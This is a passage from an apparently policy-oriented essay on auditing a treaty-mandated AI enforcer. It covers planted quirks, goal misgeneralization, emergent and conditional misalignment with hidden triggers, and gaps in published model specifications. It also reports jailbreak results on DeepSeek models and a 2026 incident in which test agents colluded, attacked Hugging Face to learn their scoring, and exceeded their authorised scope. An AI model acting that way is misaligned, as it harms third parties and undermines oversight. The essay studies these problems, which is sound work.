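In all these experiments, researchers deliberately trained the behaviours into a model, usually in a short final stage of training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the behaviours easier to find, because fine-tuning changes a small part of what the model represents. An unwelcome tendency in an enforcer might instead develop gradually throughout training, from many kinds of data.

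In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects white-box tools' ability to find a planted quirk. They made 61 small models, each with about a billion weights and one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and tried to make the models with a given quirk show it about equally often. How easily the tools could find the quirk still varied widely, and a method that made it easy to find in one case often made it hard to find in another.

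The most realistic of the seven methods introduced the quirk during one of the original training stages instead of adding it afterwards. The resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. The researchers also transferred quirks by training new models on the outputs of existing ones, which cut the average success rate of activation oracles from 41.1% to 16.3%.

The tools generally did best when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the quirk. Inspectors of an enforcer might not have such a version. The findings suggest that AuditBench's results for white-box tools may be too optimistic, though this study used tiny models and nobody knows whether its findings hold for much larger ones.

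Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point to an effect in the other direction in *How to train your model organism*. Planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, and damaged models can be harder to audit. Some released models had learned to answer "yes" or "no" to a question about buying a car and gave no reasons when asked to explain. Among 19 models with planted quirks, the quirks tended to be easier to read with the logit lens in those that had kept more of their general knowledge. A capable, undamaged enforcer might be easier to study in this respect. It remains unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026).

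### What the auditors already knew

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the investigator has instructions to find one. It gets ten guesses, at least nine of which are wrong, with no penalty for wrong guesses. An inspector who examined an honest enforcer this way would produce ten accusations, and a government that wanted an excuse to leave the treaty could cite any of them.

The 2025 game had no harmless models either. Taylor and colleagues included some, but their blue team at first suspected all of them. For a treaty, clearing an honest enforcer matters as much as catching a dishonest one, because inspection is meant to let rival powers trust the enforcer. Few of these experiments measured how well auditors can recognize an honest model.

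The objectives planted in these games can also be stated in a sentence. An answer that short would be enough if inspectors correctly concluded that an enforcer subtly favored Russia's interests, because they could then reject it. If they instead found that it was slightly reluctant to act against governments that had asked for foreign troops, they would want to know how strong the reluctance was, whether it extended to governments in exile, and what the enforcer would do if two rival governments each invited an army in.

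## How trained behaviour departs from a written mandate

An enforcer could act unexpectedly in a dispute between rival governments even if nobody had planted an objective in it. Its builders might have trained it in good faith on the agreed mandate, and every power might have confirmed this, but the mandate would have shaped the weights only through examples.

### From the mandate to the weights

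AI companies already train models on documents of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes guiding a model either by having it follow clear rules and decision procedures or by cultivating good values and judgement. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document that contains both background values and explicit rules. An enforcer's mandate would probably need both, because a 12-hour wait after a warning is a clear rule but preventing extortion takes judgement.

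To train a network on a written mandate, the builders first produce examples, such as simulated incident reports for an enforcer. People, or another AI model that can read the mandate, then grade possible responses by how well they fit it. Training adjusts the weights to make highly graded responses more likely. If a sentence in the mandate doesn't affect any example or grade, this training can't teach the network anything about it.

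Graders may also need guidance that isn't in the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against its Model Spec, using a grader model that is given the whole Spec. The grader was more accurate when it also had a short note on what compliance meant for each prompt. If graders used such notes during an enforcer's training, the notes would affect the enforcer's behaviour even though no treaty power had signed them.

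Builders could also put the mandate in the system prompt. The words would then reach the network directly, but how it responded to them would still depend on its training.

### Two networks with the same record

Suppose the mandate tells the enforcer to "prevent invasions", and the graders treat foreign troops as invaders unless the host government invited them. In every training example, the host country has one government, which controls the capital and holds its UN seat.

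A toy network receives two inputs. The first, x₁, is 1 if the government in the capital invited the troops and 0 if it did not. The second, x₂, is the same for the government with the UN seat. The network computes

score = 1 − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂

and stops the troops if the score is positive. Training aims for a score of 1 for invaders and −1 for invited troops. For invaders, both inputs are 0, so the score is 1 whatever the weights are. For invited troops, both inputs are 1, so the score is −1 whenever w₁ + w₂ = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 therefore give a perfect result on every training example.

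Training changes each weight in proportion to its input. The two inputs are always equal, so each step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. Two training runs that differ only in their starting weights could end like this:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Trained weights (w₁, w₂) | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 1.1 |
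| Score for troops nobody invited | 1 | 1 |
| Score for troops the only government invited | −1 | −1 |
| Score for troops that only the government with the UN seat invited | 0.1 (stops them) | −0.1 (lets them in) |

Now a country splits between two rival governments. One holds the capital, and the other has fled to a provincial city but keeps the UN seat. A neighbouring state sends troops at the second government's request. Network A stops them and network B lets them in.

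Nobody could tell from the mandate or the test record which network the builders had produced. Both networks are consistent with the mandate, and they would give the same scores in a million more tests if every country in those tests had a single government.

In this example, a government with the weights could find out by looking at two numbers. With a real enforcer, it could test its private copy on the split country, but only if it thought of that case beforehand, along with variations such as a rival government that won the last election or an invitation that came after the troops arrived.

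Even then, the government wouldn't know whether the answer was correct, since "prevent invasions" doesn't settle whose invitation counts. If the powers had written that only the government with the UN seat may invite troops, network A would be breaking the mandate, even though its weights and perfect record would be the same. Diplomats can fill a gap in the mandate, but if the mandate is clear and the network departs from it, the builders have to change the training.

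Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification, meaning that many networks fit the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the network that results from training depends on the tendencies built into its design and on random effects such as its starting weights.

### Game-playing agents that learned the wrong goal

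The first experiments on this problem used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers had rewarded it only for reaching the coin, so the reward was correct. They call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

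In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether colour or shape mattered, just as the toy network's training had not settled whether the capital or the UN seat did.

A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. An enforcer trained in a period when more surveillance always helped to keep the peace might go on expanding surveillance after the expansion stopped being useful.

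Shah and colleagues found a similar effect when circumstances changed over time. Their agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps did not have this problem.

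More varied training also helped in the coin game, where goal misgeneralization became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels. A training example can help in this way only if the two candidate goals call for different behaviour in it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such examples distinguishing. In the chest game, most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests distinguish an agent that wants only chests from one that also wants keys, while most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests do not.

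The coin result is encouraging because it suggests that a small share of split countries in the training data might be enough to teach an enforcer whose invitation counts. But Langosco and colleagues knew which two goals they needed to separate. The builders of an enforcer would have to anticipate how a network could misread each duty in the mandate.

### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the examples. For *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. This happened in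 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the more recent GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In a control experiment, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a lesson on security. The model didn't become broadly misaligned in these tests, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the examples matters.

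Nobody has established why training on bad examples of a narrow task can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), one explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about what kind of author it is imitating, and then imitates that author everywhere. Another is that the changes that help with the narrow task happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) leaves the question open because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods.

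The headline rates call for some caution. The same model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time on a larger set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) also reports the objection that narrow fine-tuning is a poor stand-in for full training, where any bad examples would be mixed with a great many good ones.

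Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested models fine-tuned on mixtures of insecure code and good data. The good data made the models look much better on the standard questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its fine-tuning data was insecure code. But when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rate was still 22.3%.

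The cue can also be non-technical. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When users said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when they said they were bored on a road trip. The researchers also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good conversation. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code.

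These experiments are small and artificial, and mixing in good data usually reduced the harm. They matter for an enforcer because they show another way a model can acquire a backdoor that nobody planted. Suppose a few graders had approved deceptive warnings in simulated naval incidents. The finished enforcer might be honest in every standard test but deceptive when a case involved the sea. As in the auditing games, inspectors would know better what to look for if they also had the training data.

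### Gaps and conflicts in published specifications

The specifications that AI companies publish are much longer than "prevent invasions", but they still leave many cases open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They took a list of 3,307 values, including "national sovereignty" and "diplomatic cooperation", and had AI models write user requests in which two of them conflicted. They put more than 300,000 of these scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least two of the models differed significantly in which value they favoured. In more than 70,000, most of the models diverged.

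Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, because models from different companies follow different specifications. Zhang and colleagues got more informative results by checking five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. Three AI judges read the document and voted on whether each response complied. They judged all five models non-compliant in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five disagreed strongly with one another.

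Zhang and colleagues argue that if five quite different responses all fail, the specification may be at fault. In some scenarios, answering would break a safety rule, and refusing would break the instruction to assume users have good intentions. In other scenarios, very different responses all passed. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The Model Spec gave the judges no basis for preferring one response to another.

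The judges also disagreed about what the document meant. One user wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that this complied because the course contained nothing false, but Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not, because leaving out established science made the course inaccurate. Across 5,000 responses, pairs of judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. The Fleiss' kappa for all three judges was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

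The researchers designed the scenarios to force conflicts, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use. But an enforcer would also meet many conflicts that someone had designed. A state planning an intervention would look for a pretext that the mandate didn't clearly exclude, and rival powers would probably disagree about it more than three AI judges with no stake in the result would.

### How well models follow clear rules

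Recent models follow clear rules most of the time. OpenAI's test has 596 prompts covering 225 important clauses of its Model Spec. In one prompt, a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. The model complies if it writes only one. Guo and Wolfe report that GPT-4o complied with 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking with 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking with 87%. Some improvement was expected because OpenAI had changed the document since training the older models. The prompts are mostly simple, everyday requests that don't try to trick the model.

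*SpecEval* (2025) proposes that, at minimum, a model should consistently satisfy its developer's specification when the developer's own models judge it. In OpenAI's test, an OpenAI model did the grading, and it judged that even the best model fell short on about one prompt in nine.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models on specifications from OpenAI and Anthropic. They extracted rules and wrote four prompts for each: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. On the strictest rules, which use words such as "must", Claude Haiku 4.5 broke Anthropic's constitution in 0 of 88 responses, and a Claude Sonnet model broke it in 3 of 87. GPT-4o broke OpenAI's Model Spec in 58 of 160.

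Much of this gap comes from factors other than how faithfully each company trained its models. OpenAI's document seems harder to follow, since the two Claude models broke its strict rules about 19% of the time. The GPT-4o version tested was also 16 months older than the Model Spec version. GPT-5.5, which is newer than the document, did better than GPT-4o but still broke the strict rules in 31.7% of responses on a smaller set of prompts. The results also depend on the judge. On a sample of the same responses, three judges from different companies put GPT-4o's violation rate from 22.5% to 42.5%. Rhodes and Singer add that their method sometimes dropped a rule's exceptions, which makes violations look more common than they are.

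Still, the Claude results are good evidence that training on principles can generalise well. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, and the two Claude models complied about as often under pressure as with direct requests, whereas GPT-4o complied much less. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested models trained on a range of constitutions and also found that most took on the intended traits. Builders could reasonably expect an enforcer to follow a clear mandate in most ordinary cases, and in many cases where someone tries to mislead it.

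Following its mandate most of the time may not be enough for an enforcer. Even if the 88 prompts were a random sample of the situations that Claude Haiku 4.5 will meet, finding no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, by the 3/n rule. Since every prompt came from a rule in the document, the test also couldn't show how the models behave where there is no rule.

### Proposals for settling open cases

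*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* acknowledges that the mandate will have gaps. The powers would negotiate explicit compromises on the disputes they can foresee, perhaps including an exception for Taiwan, which the author would regret but thinks might be necessary to get China to agree. For everything else, the essay proposes a panel that would interpret the mandate much as courts interpret statutes. Its members could be people, AI systems, or people with AI assistance.

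If a panel decided how to treat a split country, the powers wouldn't have to predict what the network would do, so the enforcer's dispositions would matter less. The enforcer would still have to detect that the case was open and refer it. In the toy example, this looks feasible. Networks A and B score the disputed troops at 0.1 and −0.1, far from the 1 and −1 of the training examples, so a rule that refers every score near zero would catch both. But if the starting weights had differed by 2, the trained weights would be 2 and 0. That network would give the disputed troops a score of 1, the same as a clear invader, and would stop them without referring the case to the panel. A panel might also be too slow if the troops were already moving.

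The essay also suggests that the enforcer could resolve ambiguities itself. It could simulate a specified group of people and do what they would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the powers in proportion to their strength. This would be fast, and a government with the weights could run the simulation on a list of likely disputes before it signed. But the simulation would also be a product of training. The powers could compare it with a real panel on some disputes, but even if the two agreed on those, they might not agree on the next one.

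Another of the essay's ideas is to have one system decide what to do, a second check that the decision is within the mandate, and a third carry it out. The check would be most useful if different builders trained the second system on different examples, because a system that learned from the same examples as the first could easily make the same mistake about split countries.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law, proposes a more modest system than an enforcer. Each state would keep its own AI agents, which would follow its instructions but refuse to breach a designated treaty. The states would agree on the treaty's text, and the builders would design the agents to treat it as a fixed limit on which goals they may accept and how they may pursue them. The article argues that this would make promises between states more credible, reduce the need for intrusive monitoring, and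 leave fewer opportunities to exploit loopholes.

The agents could interpret the treaty using the standard rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the states could write special rules of interpretation and set up a body to rule on disputes. International lawyers have long experience with both, so the states wouldn't have to invent a method for reading an AI's mandate. The article presents all this as technically promising but unproven.

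Refusing is also easier than enforcing. An agent that is unsure whether an order breaches the treaty can decline it and ask, usually with little harm. An enforcer that is unsure whether troops are invaders has no equally safe option, because waiting may let an invasion succeed.

Either kind of treaty would need unusual drafting, because treaties usually bind states and this one would have to spell out what the AI itself must do. Rhodes and Singer looked for obligations that an AI system could itself obey or break in a single response or action. These made up 68.0% of the obligations in the AI companies' specifications, but only 32.3% of those in laws on AI transparency. The laws mostly bind companies, even where the subject is what an AI system tells its users.

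A panel's rulings could also become new training examples. In the toy network, if the panel decides that the government with the UN seat may invite troops, the builders add that case with a target score of −1. The only weights that then fit all the examples are w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, so the retrained network will also stop troops that only the government in the capital invited, although the panel never ruled on that case. In a network with billions of weights, nobody could list all the other cases that a ruling had changed, so the powers would have to test the enforcer again after every update.

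## What outsiders learned from systems already released

Outsiders have examined systems that governments and companies had already put into use. Unlike in an auditing game, nobody knew beforehand what there was to find. None of these systems had anything like an enforcer's powers, but one helped courts convict drivers and another helped a city decide whom to investigate. They range from ordinary code, which a programmer can read line by line, to language models, whose weights nobody can read that way.

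### A breath tester's source code

Police in New Jersey measured drivers' blood alcohol with a machine called the Alcotest. A reading of 0.08% or more was enough to convict. Twenty defendants challenged the machine, and Justice Hoens's opinion in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) describes how the state's Supreme Court responded.

The manufacturer, Draeger, at first refused to disclose the source code, so the retired judge whom the court had appointed to hear the evidence relied on black-box tests, in which the machine measured samples of known concentration. It did well, and he declared it reliable in February 2007. When Draeger joined the case, the court ordered an independent review of the code because convictions depended on the machine, though it saw some sense in the view that how a machine works might not matter if it always measures correctly.

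The Alcotest measures each breath sample twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, a sensor that reacts to alcohol. Two samples give four readings, and the machine reports the lowest. If the readings disagree too much, the driver gives a third sample, which makes six readings, but the program had set aside memory for only four. The second sample's fuel-cell reading could get lost, and if it was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead.

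Suppose the first sample reads 0.100 on both sensors, the second reads 0.081 and 0.079, and the third reads 0.082 and 0.081. The last two samples agree, so the correct result is their lowest reading, 0.079, which the machine should report as 0.07. The faulty program would skip the 0.079 and report 0.08, which is enough to convict.

An expert working for Draeger found this error by examining the code. Tests on known samples could easily have missed it, because the machine takes a third sample only when the first two disagree. The court estimated that this might ordinarily happen to as many as 5% of drivers. The state had also loosened the rule on how closely readings must agree, which almost eliminated third samples and made the error harder to notice. Once the experts understood the error, they knew exactly which results it could affect, and the court ordered the state to recalculate them.

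But neither of the independent experts noticed in the code that the program sometimes adjusted for an ageing fuel cell, which reads too low. It raised the fuel-cell reading by up to 25% of the difference between the two sensors. If the infrared reading was 0.090 and the fuel-cell reading was 0.082, it could add 0.002. The court learned of this only because Draeger's programmer mentioned it near the end of his testimony.

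The defendants argued that the code might contain other hidden adjustments. The court disagreed, partly because the machine had measured known samples correctly and partly because the fuel-cell reading was sometimes the higher of the two. The court used the machine's outputs to settle a doubt that the code review had left open.

The review took just over six months, from the court's order in April 2007 to the judge's second report in November. The order, reproduced in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun*, gave the software experts 90 days with the code. A defence expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, but the court decided that most were matters of style and that only the memory error could produce a wrong result. A later case before the same court concerned the machines' calibration, which nobody could have checked by reading the code.

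Outsiders found a rare fault, traced its consequences and got it corrected, which is the best result that supporters of publication could hope for. Similar review would probably benefit an enforcer's ordinary code, such as a program that imposes a 12-hour wait after a warning.

### A welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam

From 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a trained model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model scored each person from 0 to 1 using 315 inputs, including age, gender, languages and caseworkers' comments. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists working with the magazine WIRED, contacted dozens of cities about such systems, and only Rotterdam handed over its model.

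The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree asks up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and the answers lead to a number. The model adds up the numbers from all the trees and scales the total to get the score. Anyone can read a single tree, but the effect of one answer depends on the others. Suppose there were only two trees. The first adds 2 points for mothers and 1 for fathers, and the second subtracts 1 point from women under 30. Then being a woman has these effects:

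- It adds a point for older parents.
- It makes no difference for young parents or for older people without children.
- It subtracts a point for young people without children.

With 500 trees and 315 inputs, nobody could work out by reading how the model treated women, so the journalists had to run it.

They first compared the scores of real people in the city's data. To isolate the effect of gender, they then made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one copy and to a woman in the other, and left everything else alone. If c stands for a person's other characteristics, a model that ignores gender satisfies

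P(high risk | woman, c) = P(high risk | man, c)

They repeated both tests for other characteristics, counting the top tenth of scores as high risk. The two tests sometimes gave quite different results:

| Characteristic | Comparing real people | Changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Having children | Parents over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7 | Over-represented by a factor of 1.09 with one child |
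| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

Most of the difference for parents therefore came from other traits that parents tend to share. Age had the largest effect of any input. Changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with young people scoring highest.

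The journalists couldn't test every combination of inputs either. They built a few profiles based on these results and on interviews with people the city had investigated. The model rated a migrant mother as high-risk more than five times as often as a single Dutch man. The journalists found this combination because they already had reason to suspect it, and the model could still contain a harmful combination that nobody suspected.

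### What the journalists needed besides the model

The journalists needed records to run the model file, but Rotterdam refused to release its training data, citing privacy. It sent charts instead, and accidentally left the real data in their source code. The data contained no names or postcodes, and the journalists decided to use it.

They also learned from this accident why the model's treatment of young people was unreliable. The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Nobody could have seen from the 500 trees that the model had so little data on young people for its most influential input.

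The journalists never got records showing who in the data had actually broken the rules. They could show that the model gave some groups higher scores, but not whether it was wrong about those groups more often. Inspectors who found that an enforcer warned one bloc twice as often as another would have the same problem. They would need to know how often each bloc had broken the rules, and the blocs would probably disagree about that.

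Reading the code did reveal a script for checking whether the model selected too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it hadn't used the script.

The journalists spent nearly two years obtaining their material. Rotterdam agreed to hand over the model in autumn 2022, and the journalists published their findings within months. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that six years passed between the model's introduction and the first full public account. The city had stopped using the model by then. The Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives February 2022 as the end date, though Lighthouse Reports says the city put the model on hold in mid-2021, after the city's own tests had found similar bias.

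The city retrained the model every year, so the findings strictly apply only to the last version. Only 70% of the inputs were the same in 2020–2021 as in 2017–2018. An enforcer that improved itself could change much faster.

As in Rotterdam, journalists tested which people the French welfare agency's models were more likely to flag. Le Monde had obtained the source code of three models that the agency used between 2010 and 2023, and Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes the tests.

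### Tests of DeepSeek's models

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its language model R1 in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion weights, so it was even harder for outsiders to read than the Rotterdam trees. But they could run it without DeepSeek's permission, and many did.

NIST, a US government agency, published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* about eight months after R1's release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American agents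 to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI was not a neutral inspector. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that American AI dominates. Because the weights are public, a Chinese or a neutral laboratory could run its own tests and dispute the results. But some of CAISI's tests are private, so others couldn't repeat the whole evaluation without its help. Publishing an enforcer's weights would settle fewer disputes if each power kept its tests secret.

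CrowdStrike, an American security company, asked DeepSeek's R1 to do 50 programming tasks while varying the line of the system prompt that said who the code was for. With no such description, 19% of the code had serious security flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, although the location had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that mentions of Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

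CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the prompt and ran each task five times per version, for 250 runs per version. The Tibet result therefore amounts to 68 flawed programs, about 20 more than the usual rate would give. With so many versions, a few large differences could arise by chance, so the pattern across several sensitive words is better evidence than any single figure. The language model that graded the code agreed with a person on whether it was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85, so its error rate was about as large as the Tibet effect. That matters less if the errors were equally common with and without the political words.

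CrowdStrike also found that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. The model sometimes worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing. Because CrowdStrike ran its own copy, without the filters DeepSeek might apply to its app, it could conclude that the refusals came from the weights. It couldn't establish why the code got worse, but it suspects emergent misalignment, in which training on political restrictions gave the model negative associations with certain groups that then affected its programming.

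Other researchers have confirmed the political restrictions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its outputs. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups reduced the refusals by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights, while largely preserving its other abilities. With a closed model, outsiders would have had trouble telling whether such refusals came from the model or from a filter around it.

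None of this work tests the security of R1's code. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classifies CrowdStrike's result as an AI incident but does not repeat the experiment, and no independent replication seems to exist. R1's weights have been available to download for well over a year, but nobody has publicly settled whether this striking claim about them is correct.

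### When refusals disappear but the slant remains

Even a well-established behaviour can change into a form that the usual test doesn't detect. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examined nine open-weight models, including several generations of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. On politically sensitive Chinese topics, refusals became more common from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell to zero in Qwen3.5. The answers became more slanted with each generation, and Qwen3.5's had the highest possible score for slant. Someone who counted only refusals would have wrongly concluded that the censorship had ended.

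An enforcer could pass a simple test in a similar way. If inspectors counted how often it refused to act against a particular state, a new version might pass by never refusing, while describing that state's invasions as minor incidents and responding weakly. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare its reports with what had happened.

Later models have needed their own evaluations. NIST's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, produced a mix of results that nobody could have inferred from those for DeepSeek. It found the model potentially more robust against jailbreaking and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models, but the model still helped CAISI's testers develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

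Publishing weights can also spread a behaviour before anyone understands it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products built on DeepSeek's models can inherit their restrictions without users knowing. If states built their own police or border systems from an enforcer's published weights, those systems might inherit its faults.

### Findings that began inside the model

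In all the language-model cases above, people learned about the behaviour by running the model and reading its outputs. Cases where someone noticed a behaviour in the weights first are harder to find.

One comes from gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it can read. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* describes an attempt to find unusual tokens by calculating the length of each embedding. For numbers e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, the length is

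‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

so an embedding of (3, 4) has length 5. Training changes these numbers, so an unusual length may be a sign of how training treated the token. Among the longest embeddings were common English words such as "code", but also many odd phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites.

OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 uses the same list of tokens as gpt-oss, so the analyst tried some of the odd ones on it. Asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that apparently means "people". It could also translate some of the website phrases, which suggests they were in its training data. The documentation for gpt-oss described its training data only in general terms.

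About six weeks after the release of gpt-oss, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) dates to 5 August, an analyst had used the lengths of token embeddings in the weights to narrow a list of about 200,000 tokens to a few worth trying. The analyst learned what those tokens did only by giving them to the models. A reader objected that several factors affect an embedding's length, so length alone can't be conclusive. Inspectors of an enforcer could still use the method to find inputs that its training had barely covered, where its responses might be least predictable.

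The second case involved one of the same models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between models by comparing their activations. They gave two models the same texts and trained a tool similar to a sparse autoencoder to describe both sets of activations:

activations of A ≈ shared features + features only A has

activations of B ≈ shared features + features only B has

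The researchers then tested the features that might matter by strengthening or weakening them.

Researchers found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a behaviour they hadn't known about beforehand. When they strengthened the feature, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to supply texts it would normally refuse to reproduce, though it usually made them up. Their paper appeared about six months after the model's release.

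This is probably the best example of outsiders discovering an unsuspected behaviour from a released model's internal workings. Even so, they had to run the models to collect 100 million pairs of activations, and anyone who had asked the model for song lyrics might have discovered the refusals sooner. Most of the features that seemed unique to one model did not match any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. In a comparison of Qwen with Meta's Llama, all three runs found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but only two found a feature in Llama for American exceptionalism.

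Inspectors could use this method to compare an enforcer with an ordinary language model, even one of a different design. It might draw their attention to something they would not have thought to test. It would also find many harmless differences, because an enforcer is supposed to behave differently from a chatbot.

### What developers learn about their own models

An AI company has everything publishing a model's weights would give outsiders, and it also has the training data, earlier checkpoints, operating records and the staff who built the model. If full access were enough to know a model's dispositions, companies should rarely be surprised by their own models.

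In July 2026, some of the agents OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI had the agents' weights throughout, but according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), it did not find that they had probably carried out the attack until the 20th, a week after the attack ended.

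In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluation organisation METR then reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. An inspector with only the weights would not have had the record of those exchanges.

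In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem by running the model. This failure would matter in an enforcer because a mandate is of little use if the system sometimes goes beyond it.

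Outsiders with a copy of GPT-6.1 Astra could have run similar tests, so publishing an enforcer's weights might let rival powers catch such a problem even if the builder wanted to hide it. But outsiders would start with less information than OpenAI, which was still surprised in July.

### Behaviours that nobody has found

All these cases involve behaviours that somebody found. They can't show what share of a system's behaviours outsiders discover, because nobody knows how many the outsiders missed. Audits of models with planted objectives provide that number, but only for the planted behaviours.

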